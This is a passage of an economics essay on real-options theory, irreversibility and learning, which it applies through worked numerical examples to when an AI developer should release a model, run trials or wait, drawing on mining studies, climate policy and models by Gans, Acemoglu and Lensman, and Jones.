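Suppose entry costs 100, the interest rate is 5 percent, volatility is 20 percent and the growth rate is either 0 or 3 percent. A firm should wait for yearly profits of about 9.3 if it knows growth is zero, or about 7.7 if it knows growth is 3 percent. If the firm thinks the two rates are equally likely, Gierens and Neumann's formula for the lowest possible threshold gives about 8.6, so the correct threshold is between 8.6 and 9.3. Under the ordinary rule, the firm would enter at 2.9, where expected profits first cover the cost.

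Whether a stronger belief in growth raises or lowers the threshold depends on what the investor receives. In Gierens and Neumann's model, the firm collects all future profits after it enters, so confidence in growth is a reason to enter sooner. In the model of Décamps and colleagues, the investor receives a lump sum equal to the project's current value, so it has more reason to wait for a larger sum if it believes that value is growing fast.

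The path of past profits also matters, which it does not in the original model. Suppose two firms began with the same beliefs and both now see profits of 9, but over the past two years profits have risen from 6 in the first firm's market and fallen from 12 in the second's. The first firm will be more confident of high growth, so it may be right to enter while the second is right to wait.

The learning can be very slow. In Gierens and Neumann's equations, the typical size of a year's change in belief is close to

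[(high growth − low growth)/volatility] × π(1 − π),

where π is the probability that growth is high. With the figures above, a firm that starts at even odds will typically shift its belief by only about 4 percentage points in a year. A firm that starts at 5 percent will shift by less than one. Beliefs move most when the firm is undecided and hardly at all when it is nearly sure.

When the two growth rates are easier to tell apart, the firm learns more from each year of waiting, so it should demand higher profits before it enters. The gain from being told the true rate at once is smaller, because the firm would soon have found it out anyway. In Gierens and Neumann's numerical examples, this gain is generally no more than a single-digit percentage of the cost of entry.

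This kind of learning is closer to the problem of releasing an AI model. The model is either dangerous or not, and only the developer's estimate of the danger changes during the wait. There is no fluctuating price to reveal whether the model is dangerous.

### Evidence from firms and experiments

Mines are well suited to testing these theories because opening or expanding one involves large costs that the owner cannot recover, the owner can usually postpone the decision, and the price of the metal is public.

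Harchaoui and Lasserre (2001), in *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment*, studied capacity investments by Canadian copper mines. They calculated the copper price that should trigger investment under the theory and compared it with what the mines had done. The model explained the timing and size of the investments satisfactorily. Simulations in which the copper price tends to return to its average suggested that this finding is robust. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported a test that rejects the net present value rule as an explanation of the mines' decisions.

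*When are real options exercised?* (Moel and Tufano, 1999) uses a larger sample but addresses a slightly different question. It tracks the yearly opening and closing of 285 developed gold mines in North America from 1988 to 1997. An owner can reopen a closed mine, but closing and reopening both cost money, so real options theory implies that owners will keep some unprofitable mines open for a while and will be slow to reopen closed ones when the price recovers. The data confirmed many of the theory's predictions. The version published in 2002 adds that closures also depended on managerial factors specific to each firm, which a strict real options model leaves out.

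Kellogg (2014) studied oil drilling in Texas, mainly in fields with a single operator, so that drilling by neighbouring firms would not complicate the analysis. Drilling responded to oil price volatility as real options theory implies.

Most firms have neighbours and watch what they do. Decaire, Gilje and Taillard (2020), in *Real Option Exercise*, found that a firm is much more likely to start a project when its peers have done so. Their data cover $107.9 billion of natural gas drilling projects in North American shale fields, including wells that firms could have drilled but did not. Peers' decisions explained as much of firms' behaviour as standard variables such as volatility. This is consistent with the theory if firms learn from one another's wells, but an analyst who looked only at prices would miss the influence of peers.

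The clearest evidence against the simple threshold also comes from copper. In *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build*, Marmer and Slade (2018) studied historical data on when new copper mines opened in the United States. These mines took a long time to build, and for many of them, greater uncertainty lowered the price at which the owner decided to go ahead, the opposite of what the standard model implies. One explanation is that an owner who waits for a high price before starting will still be building while the price is high. An owner who has already started can sell at that price, and can often limit the loss by stopping work if the price collapses. McDonald and Siegel's model leaves out this reason for starting early because it assumes that the firm receives its project as soon as it pays.

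Stock markets provide some indirect evidence. In Pindyck's 1986 capacity model, the right to expand later accounts for more than half of a firm's value when volatility is 20 percent or higher. He compares this with Kester's 1984 estimates for 15 firms in five industries. For most of the firms, existing capital accounted for half or less of market value. Its share was a fifth to a third in electronics and computers, where demand is volatile, and more than half in tires and food processing. This fits the theory but is weak support for it, because investors will also pay more for a firm whose growth they think is nearly certain.

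Experiments can control what people expect to learn, which field studies rarely can. In Rauchs and Willinger (1996), *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, subjects made a choice presented as a portfolio decision and later one presented as an investment decision. The experimenters varied how much information subjects could expect to receive between the two choices. Those who expected more information kept their first choice more flexible, as Henry's result implies.

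There is good evidence that people and firms delay when they expect to learn more, and fairly good evidence that a simple comparison of benefits and costs fails to describe what they do. The exact multiples in the table above have much less support. The field studies also come from industries that suit the theory unusually well, with a traded product and a long record of prices.

### Where the formula is a poor guide

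The threshold is easier to calculate when the product is traded, because investors can cancel out the risk. Someone who holds the right to open a copper mine can sell copper short, so that gains on one offset losses on the other. The combination is briefly riskless, so it must earn the riskless interest rate. As Pindyck explains, investors can then calculate the threshold without assumptions about people's attitudes to risk or the right discount rate.

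Pindyck points out that this may not work for a new product unrelated to anything on the market. It does not work for the benefits and harms that an AI model brings to the public, because nobody trades them as assets. An analyst can still derive a threshold, but has to choose the discount rate, and Pindyck notes that no theory determines the correct one. With no expected growth and a volatility of 20 percent, the threshold is 2.6 times the cost at a discount rate of 2 percent and 1.6 times at 8 percent.

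If investors are risk-neutral, greater volatility always increases the value of the right to invest. McDonald and Siegel show that it can reduce that value if investors are risk-averse and the project tends to do badly when the whole market does, because greater volatility then raises the return investors demand.

The model is also poorly suited to sudden disasters. Because V never falls below zero, the most the firm can lose is the cost I it chose to pay. McDonald and Siegel do allow for a sudden collapse in which V drops to zero and the opportunity disappears, for example because someone else introduces a better product. They describe it by a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the collapse happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate of 4 percent a year has the same effect as adding 4 percentage points to the discount rate. In the first worked case, it lowers the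 threshold from 2 to about 1.6 times the cost.

A possible disaster of that kind is a reason to hurry, because it would destroy a waiting firm's opportunity. In the release example, however, the disaster results from acting, and waiting lets the developer avoid it.

If we treat the release's expected harm as the cost in the model, comparing the ratio of benefit to cost with a threshold cannot show whether a test is worth waiting for. The expected benefit is 95 and the expected harm is 50, so the ratio is 1.9, slightly below the threshold of 2 in the first case. The ratio is the same for the perfect test, which made waiting worthwhile, and for the weak test, which could not change the decision.

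Finally, the threshold depends on an estimate of volatility. A mining company can make one from decades of metal prices, but the developer of an unreleased model has no such record, and guesses between 10 and 40 percent would put the threshold between 1.4 and 3.7 times the cost. A single figure also wouldn't describe the developer's situation, because its estimate of danger changes quickly when a test is informative and barely changes otherwise. To value a delay, the developer needs to know what it could learn from tests, how soon, and whether it could learn this without releasing the model.

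## Whether information comes from time, research or the act itself

Economists call learning independent if the information arrives through time or research whether or not anyone acts, and dependent if only the action produces it. Learning in the release example has so far been independent, because the year of testing reveals any danger while the weights stay private. If the danger would show only once the public was using the model, the developer would learn nothing by waiting a year. Waiting would then be worth 40.5 and releasing now 45, so the developer should release now.

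Fisher and Hanemann count research as independent learning if it can go ahead without the development, even though it costs money and somebody has to decide to do it. A plan to flood a valley may be the reason biologists start studying the valley's plants, but what they learn comes from their study and not from the flooding. The planner should pay for the study if it costs less than the expected value of the information.

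### When only acting brings information

Freeman and, in a separate 1984 paper, J. R. Miller and F. Lad pointed out that dependent learning can reverse the case for delay. If developing land is the only way to discover the consequences, a planner who leaves it alone will know no more next year than she does today. Developing part of it would give her information for deciding about the rest.

Fisher and Hanemann reply that the practical importance of this point depends in each case on whether development is the only source of the information and how much development is needed to get it.

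An oil company off the coast of California, for example, may not know whether the seabed holds enough oil to be worth extracting, and it will probably have to drill exploratory wells to find out. Here the uncertainty is about the benefits of development. In most decisions to which economists had applied quasi-option value, it was mainly about the environmental costs of development or the benefits of preservation. Scientists usually reduce this uncertainty through research, such as a study of the medicinal properties of wild plants. Clearing a forest does not show whether its plants contain a useful drug. Fisher and Hanemann believe that learning that does not depend on development is often the more relevant case, though they argue this from examples rather than a survey of actual decisions.

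### How large the first step has to be

Freeman assumed that any development, however little, reveals everything. According to *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010), this assumption implies that the planner should never leave the whole tract untouched. She should either develop all of it at once or develop the smallest possible piece and wait for the result.

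Suppose that, in the earlier example of Freeman's model, developing the whole tract now brings an immediate benefit of 15 instead of 25. Developed land still brings a later gain of 60 or loss of 40 at even odds, so full development is worth 25. Waiting is still worth 10 without learning and 30 with it. A planner who develops a tiny piece and learns the truth can also expect 30.

When a tiny step reveals everything, the planner's best plan is nearly the same under dependent learning as under independent learning. She takes the step and otherwise holds back.

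The result is quite different if the planner learns more by developing more. Suppose her chance of learning the truth equals the share of the tract she develops, so that developing half gives her an even chance. Her best first step is now to develop seven-eighths of the tract, which is worth 25.3, only slightly more than the 25 from developing all of it.

Fisher and Hanemann call the relationship between the amount of development and the information it yields the "information production function". The policy conclusion depends on how quickly its returns diminish. If the first few wells provide most of the information, dependent learning supports drilling those wells but not committing to the whole oil field.

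### Testing value and waiting value

Attanasi and Montesano think that information usually increases with development. A company that drills deeper is more likely to find out whether there is oil, and felling a few trees reveals less about the survival of a species than felling many. They also allow for information that may arrive without development. The waiting value is what the planner gains from this information, and the testing value is what she gains in addition if she can also learn by developing.

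Suppose that keeping a tract undeveloped for one more period costs 20 in lost income. After that, preserving it will either be worth 100 or cost 150, with equal probability. If the planner waits, she has a 50 percent chance of learning which before she decides again. Developing part of the tract now raises this chance by 1 percentage point for every 3 percent of the tract she develops.

If she can learn only by waiting, she should leave the whole tract undeveloped for now, which is worth 5 more than developing all of it immediately. If she can also learn by developing, Attanasi and Montesano's formulas imply that she should develop 35 percent, which raises the gain to about 7. The waiting value is therefore 5 and the testing value about 2.

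Suppose keeping the tract undeveloped costs 30 instead of 20. A planner who could learn only by waiting would develop the whole tract immediately, because the chance of useful news would not justify the cost. A planner who can also learn by developing should leave 35 percent undeveloped. Being able to learn by developing makes her develop more land when the cost of waiting is low and less when it is high.

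In their model, the planner cannot restore land used for the test. A trial that she can end costs less. In the release example, suppose the danger shows only in use, but the developer can give a limited group hosted access for a year and then withdraw it. The trial brings no benefit of its own and costs 20 if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is 0.05 × 20 = 1. If the trial reveals whether the model is dangerous, testing first is worth 85.5 − 1 = 84.5, compared with 45 for releasing now, so the testing value is 39.5.

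If private tests could identify half of all dangerous models, waiting for them would be worth 63, so the waiting value would be 63 − 45 = 18. Running the trial during the same year would bring the total to 84.5 again, so the testing value would be 84.5 − 63 = 21.5. A trial adds less when the private tests are better.

If there are no useful private tests, the trial is worth running as long as it would expose a dangerous model more than about 12 percent of the time. But the harm during the trial has to stay small. If one member of the trial group could cause the full loss of 1,000, the plan would be worth 85.5 − 50 = 35.5, which is less than releasing the model immediately.

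Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study trials of this kind, which they call beta tests. In their model, a trial with enough users is certain to produce information. With fewer users, the chance is the fraction of the necessary number who take part, raised to a power below one. A trial with 1 percent of the necessary users has a 10 percent chance of producing information if the power is 0.5, and a 63 percent chance if it is 0.1. A developer would need to know the power to use this formula, but nobody has measured it for AI models.

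They also assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society about the harms, so a developer may choose a full release when society would prefer a trial. They propose that a regulator decide whether a new system must go through a trial and, after seeing the results, whether the developer may release it widely. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a trial that a developer chose to run itself.

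### Adoption when society learns with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy that can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI, sector by sector. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have already adopted it will be unable to switch back. Society learns only from the passage of time, as each year without a disaster makes it a little more confident that there will not be one.

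Let N be what a sector produces in a year with the new technology and O what it produces with the old one. These grow at the rates g_N and g_O, and r is the discount rate. The current probability that a disaster will ever happen is π, and h is its hazard rate if it is going to happen. After a disaster, a sector is stuck with the new technology with probability s and then causes yearly damage of k times N, where k is at least one. If the two technologies suit every sector equally well, a sector should adopt when

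N − O > π × h × s × [O/(r − g_O) + (k − 1)N/(r − g_N)].

The left side is the sector's gain from using the new technology now. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck with it. That loss is the old output the sector can no longer produce plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new output, summed over all future years.

At first, π is high and N is barely larger than O, so few or no sectors should adopt the technology. As π falls and N rises further above O, the condition holds first for the sectors with the least potential damage and later for the others. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption starts slowly and speeds up once society is nearly sure that the technology is safe.

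The most surprising result is that faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. Damage grows with the technology's capabilities, because a system that writes better text, for example, also produces more persuasive disinformation. If damage grows forever at the technology's growth rate, g_N, its present value is this year's damage divided by r − g_N, where r is the discount rate. With a discount rate of 4 percent, raising the growth rate from 2.6 to 3.8 percent reduces the divisor from 1.4 to 0.2 percentage points, so the same initial damage has seven times the present value.

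Faster growth also makes the new technology more productive, but a sector that waits a year can still adopt it later, so it loses only the extra output it would have gained in the meantime. When growth is nearly as high as the discount rate, most of the technology's value lies in the distant future, and a few years' delay takes away little of it. A sector stuck with the technology after a disaster would suffer losses throughout that long future.

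In their numerical example, the old technology grows at 2 percent a year and the two technologies start out equally productive. The initial chance of disaster is 20 percent. A disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the adopting sectors are then stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years with the slower-growing technology and almost 60 with the faster one. Their formula gives these shares of sectors along the way, provided no disaster has happened:

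| Year | Remaining chance of disaster | Adoption if the new technology grows at 2.6% | Adoption if it grows at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology has the higher share at year 20. Adoption begins after about 9 years with the faster technology and about 18 with the slower one, because the faster one becomes clearly more productive sooner. Later, the greater potential damage matters more.

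The result holds only for large damages. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than the output of the new technology, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. But Acemoglu and Lensman add that if the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it will be large justifies a longer delay, even if the expected damage is small.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are less reliable than the direction of the effect. They depend heavily on the assumption that the new technology has no advantage at the start, so early delay loses almost nothing. If the slower-growing technology were already 50 percent more productive than the old one, then under the same formula 12 percent of sectors would adopt it immediately and all of them would within about 29 years.

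In this model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Disinformation on social media, for example, may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the chance of disaster falls.

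### Adoption when society learns from use

In a 2025 interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the only way to address AI's risks properly is to "ship product and learn". Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, uses a two-period model to study the case where harms show only in use. If AI is harmful, the chance that society discovers this in the first period equals the share of possible use that it allows, so society learns nothing if it allows no use.

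Suppose that full use gains 100 in each period if AI is harmless and loses 1,000 in each period if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. These are the same figures as in the release example, but the gain or loss now recurs. Without learning, the highest acceptable chance of harm is still one in eleven.

If society can learn from use and then stop, full adoption in the first period reveals the truth, and society continues only if AI is harmless. With a chance of harm μ, the plan is worth

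(100 − 1,100μ) + 0.9 × (1 − μ) × 100 = 190 − 1,190μ.

This is positive as long as μ is below about 16 percent. At 12 percent, society expects to lose 32 in the first period and gain about 79 in the second, so it should adopt AI even though the ordinary calculation gives a negative result.

The argument for full adoption depends on information coming in proportion to use. If a tenth of full use were enough to reveal any harm, society could expect the same gain of 79 in the second period and lose only 3.2 in the first. As with the oil wells, the need to learn from use supports only as much use as the learning requires.

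Learning from use also does little to justify very large risks. If a harmful system cost 100,000 per period instead of 1,000, it would raise the highest acceptable chance of harm from about 0.1 percent to only 0.19 percent.

On Gans's assumptions, if AI adoption cannot be reversed and the chance of harm is 8 percent, a society that expects to learn nothing would adopt AI fully. One that learns from use should adopt 58 percent at first and the rest if no harm appears. If the chance of harm is 10 percent, a society that expects to learn nothing would not adopt AI at all, but one that learns from use should adopt about 44 percent. The table compares his general results for the first period with those for a society that cannot learn.

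| How society learns | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt more | Adopt less if it would have adopted anyway; otherwise adopt more, if the news could lead to wider use |
| From time or research | No change | Adopt less if it would have adopted anyway; otherwise no change |

When information comes from time or research, Gans's results agree with Acemoglu and Lensman's that expected learning is a reason to hold back if adoption is hard to reverse. The papers differ mainly over where the information comes from. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the date of the disaster does not depend on how many sectors use the technology, so even an economy that has not adopted it learns whether it is dangerous. They defend this as a simplification and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for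 some misuses, but it is hard to see how a society could discover the effects of AI on its schools without using AI in any of them.

They also make different assumptions about the harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, half of the adopting sectors are stuck with damage that grows forever. In Gans's reversible case, harm lasts for one period and stops when society stops using AI. Gans's argument for speed is strongest in this case, but the case deserves less weight if one doubts that society could withdraw a widely used system.

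*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the Gans paper it published, concludes that there is "no reason to delay" when harms show only in real use. This is too strong, because Gans's own results support some delay when adoption is irreversible and society would otherwise adopt AI fully. In a newspaper-style article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends more small-scale experiments, so that people can identify harms while they can still limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise suggest that learning from early adoption could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first. The two papers are therefore closer in their practical advice than in their main results.

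### Firms that pilot before they commit

A company deciding whether to build AI into its operations faces a similar choice on a smaller scale. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying a system now, running a limited pilot, and waiting. The technology will be better next year, but the company does not know by how much.

A firm's yearly surplus from AI is A × c × m, where A is the importance of the task, c is the firm's skill in using AI, and m is the quality of the technology. Full deployment costs I, which the firm cannot recover. Today's quality is m₀ and next year's is M.

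If the firm deploys now, it pays I and earns this year's surplus. By next year, use will have increased its skill, but its system will capture only part of the improvement from m₀ to M, because upgrading an installed system can require new contracts and software. If the firm waits, it learns M next year and deploys only if doing so is profitable. The value of waiting is therefore the discounted average of the larger of AcM − I and zero. If the firm pays for a pilot, it has the same choice next year, but with greater skill.

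A pilot is better than waiting if the additional skill raises the expected value of next year's choice by more than the pilot costs. Immediate deployment is best if the system will capture a large enough share of the improvement. Waiting is best if neither condition holds.

Tewari's formulas and illustrative figures give the values below. Today's quality is 1, full deployment costs 2 and a pilot costs 0.12.

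| Expected quality next year | Share of improvement captured | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 20% | −0.174 | −0.103 | 0.000 | Wait |
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 | Deploy |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Pilot |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Deploy |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Pilot |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Deploy |

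Faster expected progress can favour either deployment or delay. To justify deploying now, a system must capture about 66 percent of the improvement when expected quality is 1.4, 48 percent at 1.8 and 73 percent at 2.4. The required share rises again because a firm that has run a pilot can make full use of a large improvement, while one that has already deployed is partly tied to its old system. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, by contrast, faster progress favours delay because it increases the damage from a disaster.

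As in the investment models, greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable, and here it does the same for piloting.

Unlike the trials that Attanasi and Montesano or Guerreiro and colleagues describe, Tewari's pilot gives the firm an amount of skill known beforehand, but no information about whether the technology is dangerous. News about quality arrives whether or not the firm runs a pilot. As Tewari notes, a pilot would be worth more if it could also show whether the project was viable. The model also leaves out strategic competition and considers only the firm's own gains and losses, so it cannot show whether a release is good for society. The figures are not estimates from real firms, and Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI.

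### Which hazards a developer can study before release

Gans argues that laboratory results are useful when the process under study works the same way outside the laboratory. Regulators already rely on such tests for drugs, medical treatments and buildings, and the same rules can cover AI used in those fields.

Some dangerous abilities of a model also fall into this group. Guerreiro and colleagues write that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. They describe red-teaming, in which a developer hires experts to search for weaknesses in a system, as a way to identify risks before deployment. The experts can ask a model for such help and judge its answers before the public can use it. It is much harder to learn from red-teaming how many people would misuse the model or how well others would defend themselves.

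Hazards that depend on how large numbers of people respond are the hardest to study in advance. Economic Policy's *AI harms and adoption* gives worker replacement as an example of a harm that is hard to assess without real deployment. Gans adds that a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once many people use it. In schools, generative AI may make students' work harder to assess and reduce their motivation, but over time it may also give them new ways to learn. A laboratory test may detect these harms but miss the later benefit, so it can also delay a system that would have done more good than harm.

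Even a trial with real users can miss effects that take years or a large population to appear. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this by assuming that short-run harm is an imperfect guide to long-run harm, so some uncertainty remains after every trial. Political polarisation is probably one such effect, since a trial with a few thousand users can show whether a system produces divisive material but not how it would affect an election.

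A developer planning an open-weight release can use a hosted trial to learn how people use the model on its servers and under its rules. To learn what people would do with a copy they can alter and run themselves, the developer has to release the weights, after which it can no longer withdraw the model.

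## When learning or irreversibility argues against delay

Expecting to learn from the passage of time or from research is never a reason to hurry an all-or-nothing act such as publishing a model's weights. But many other commitments are matters of degree, such as how much carbon dioxide to emit or how many people to admit to a hosted service, and for these, expected learning can justify a larger commitment today. Delay can also do permanent harm, as when a patient dies while a regulator waits for better evidence.

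### How much to commit before the news arrives

Larry Epstein set out the standard test in 1980, in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. Let x be the amount a decision-maker commits today, and π the probabilities she will hold when she chooses again. J(x, π) is the best payoff she can then expect. Epstein's condition concerns the marginal future value of the commitment, Jₓ, which is the change in J when x rises slightly:

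- If Jₓ is concave in π, better information lowers today's commitment or leaves it unchanged.
- If Jₓ is convex in π, better information raises today's commitment or leaves it unchanged.

The average of a concave function over several possible beliefs is never above its value at the average belief. Today's beliefs are the average of the beliefs she may hold later, and better information spreads those later beliefs further apart. If Jₓ is concave in beliefs, the spread lowers its average, so an extra unit of commitment becomes less attractive today. The extra unit becomes more attractive if Jₓ is convex. The proof in Mäler's *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* (2002) also requires J to be smooth and concave in x.

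Land development is a concave case. Suppose a planner can develop any share x of a tract, for an immediate benefit of 8x − 5x². In the next period, developed land will bring a gain of 12 or a loss of 8 for the whole tract, with equal probability. She can develop more land then, but cannot restore any.

If she expects no news, she will develop the rest of the tract next period whatever she does now, because development yields an average gain of 2. Today's choice then affects only the immediate benefit, which is largest when she develops 80 percent. If she expects to learn the truth, each unit she develops now has an even chance of causing a loss of 8 that she could have avoided by waiting. This expected loss of 4 lowers the best share to develop now to 40 percent.

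A simple climate problem gives the opposite result. A government chooses its emissions in each of two periods. In each period, the first unit brings a benefit of 60, and each further unit brings 1 less than the one before. The gas never decays, and the total stock S causes damage of θS²/2 after the second period, where θ is 0 or 2 with equal probability.

A government that expects no news uses the average θ of 1 and emits 20 in each period. A government that will learn θ before the second period emits 30 now. It will then emit 60 more if the gas is harmless and nothing more if it is harmful. In this problem

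Jₓ = −(x + 60) × m/(1 + m),

where m is the expected value of θ under the later beliefs. This expression is convex, so learning raises emissions today.

The gas is as permanent as the developed land, but the government can make up for high emissions now by emitting less later, so it needs less caution before the news arrives. Alistair and David Ulph's *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997) is the best-known counterexample of this kind. If even a government that expected no news would stop emitting later and wish it could remove some gas, permanence becomes a reason for caution in this problem, and expecting news would never raise the government's emissions today.

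When development is partly reversible, it is harder to predict whether expecting news will increase or reduce it. Mäler considers a planner who can restore land at a constant cost per unit, and shows that Jₓ is then neither concave nor convex. If restoring the whole tract in the land example costs 5, with a possible gain of 12 and a possible loss of 8, expecting news still reduces development from 80 to 55 percent.

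But suppose the possible gain is only 2 and the possible loss is 18. A planner who expects no news plans to restore whatever she develops, so she develops only 30 percent. A planner who expects to learn the truth has an even chance of avoiding the restoration cost, so she develops 55 percent.

### Prudence, risk aversion and spending over time

In 2000, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich asked when expected scientific progress justifies more precaution today. Their answer depends on two features of a person's utility function u. Absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, measures how much the person dislikes risk. Absolute prudence, −u‴/u″, measures how much a riskier future leads the person to consume less today.

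The result is often shortened to the claim that precaution requires prudence to be more than twice risk aversion. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) gives more exact conditions. Comparing prudence with twice risk aversion determines whether Jₓ is concave when the risk is small or the unknown quantity has only two possible values. For a broader family of utility functions, those with hyperbolic absolute risk aversion, Jₓ is concave when a curvature parameter γ is between 0 and 1, and convex when γ is above 1 or below 0.

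The two conditions coincide in the most common case, constant relative risk aversion. Absolute risk aversion is then γ/c and absolute prudence is (γ + 1)/c, where γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion and c is consumption. Prudence is more than twice risk aversion only if γ is below 1. Macroeconomists usually assume that γ is at least 1, and under that assumption this result does not support precaution.

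Narain and colleagues object that these conditions are sufficient for the irreversibility effect but not necessary. Learning may therefore still reduce the commitment when Jₓ is neither concave nor convex, but Epstein's theorem rules out a reduction when Jₓ is convex.

Narain and colleagues have a better argument about the meaning of flexibility. In one of Epstein's examples, a firm chooses its capital before it knows the price of its product, and hires workers afterwards. Depending on the technology, expecting to learn the price can raise or lower the amount of capital the firm chooses. Epstein took this as a failure of the irreversibility effect. Narain and colleagues reply that more capital can be the flexible choice, because if workers are a poor substitute for machines, a firm with few machines cannot expand much when the price is high. Their defence depends on measuring flexibility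 by the range of output the firm can reach. By that measure, expecting to learn the price moves the firm towards flexibility whether it raises or lowers capital.

The prospect of learning does not always favor the more flexible choice, as Epstein's savings problem shows. A person divides her wealth among three periods, and saving is the flexible choice because she can spend her savings later but cannot save what she has already spent. Suppose first-period savings keep their value, while second-period savings either quadruple or fall to four-ninths of their value, with equal odds. If her relative risk aversion, γ, is 0.5, expecting to learn the return before the second choice raises first-period saving from 73.5 to 74.7 percent of wealth. If γ is 2, it lowers saving from 67.9 to 67.3 percent. The changes are small even though the better return is nine times the worse one.

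In ordinary expected-utility models, γ measures both aversion to risk and unwillingness to shift consumption between dates, so we cannot tell from the example which one causes the failure. Narain and colleagues separated the two in simulations. Learning never reduced saving when people were quite willing to shift consumption, however risk-averse they were, but it could when they were unwilling, at both low and high risk aversion. A person who wants steady consumption has less reason to save against a bad return if she knows she can adjust to it later.

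*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also concludes that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails when willingness to shift consumption is low. The paper adds that the effect holds if information is worth more to someone in a more flexible position.

Narain and colleagues consider the savings case somewhat special, because project appraisals normally just add up discounted benefits. That is reasonable for a reservoir or a single factory, but less so for climate change or advanced AI, which could change the consumption of a whole society.

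### When acting and waiting both leave permanent effects

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But governments also have a reason to wait, because they cannot recover the money spent replacing power plants if warming turns out to be mild. Mäler notes that serious scholars have disagreed about whether uncertainty justifies larger or smaller cuts. Charles Kolstad, in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996), and Pindyck, in his later climate models, weigh these effects against each other.

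Suppose a government can convert its power plants now for 100 or wait one period and learn whether warming will be severe. The odds are even and the discount factor is 0.9. If warming is severe, the government will convert the plants after waiting, but the emissions in the meantime will have caused lasting damage with a present value of L. If warming is mild, it will never convert them. Acting now costs 100, and waiting has an expected cost of

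0.5 × (L + 90).

Waiting saves 55 in expected conversion costs but adds half of L in expected damage, so it is cheaper if L is below 110. If the government could recover half of its spending after good news, acting now would cost only 77.5, and it should wait only if L were below 65. A cheap way to remove the gas would instead favor waiting, because L could never exceed the cost of removal.

In Pindyck's approach, the government can act at any time, and the balance takes the form of a threshold, as in the investment models. Suppose a policy would end a constant flow of emissions for a cost that the government cannot recover. Let h be the yearly damage that one year's emissions cause while they are fresh, r the interest rate and d the fraction of the gas that disappears each year. If damage is proportional to the stock of gas and h has no expected growth, the policy prevents damage worth

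V = h/[r(r + d)].

With an interest rate of 4 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, the government should wait until V is twice the cost, as in the first investment example. The table gives the level of h at which a policy costing 100 becomes worthwhile.

| Share of gas that disappears each year | Ordinary rule | Rule that includes the value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| None | 0.16 | 0.32 |

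Uncertainty doubles the damage needed to justify action and permanence halves it, so a government facing an uncertain, permanent pollutant should act at the same level of damage as one that ignores the value of waiting and faces a pollutant that decays at 4 percent. Which irreversibility matters more depends on such figures, so knowing that pollution is permanent does not settle when to act.

### Growth, longer lives and the risk of extinction

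Some economists have applied this kind of comparison to advanced AI, which might kill everyone but might also make people richer and extend their lives. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how large an extinction risk these benefits could justify. The figures below come from the 2023 working-paper version.

In Jones's first model, society uses an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption. Society should continue as long as

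chance of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate,

with the value of life measured in years of consumption. It should therefore stop when the value of life has risen from 6 to 10.

How soon that happens depends on γ, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, society should continue for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. If γ is 2, people value life much more highly as they become richer, so society should stop after 4.5 years, when the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2 percent, society should not start at all for any γ in Jones's examples. Jones says these yearly risks are made up for illustration.

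His second model considers a single risk at the moment of adoption. When γ is 2, a person's yearly utility is 7 − 1/c, where today's consumption counts as 1. Utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, even with infinite consumption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent plus the death rate, so welfare without AI is

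7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325.

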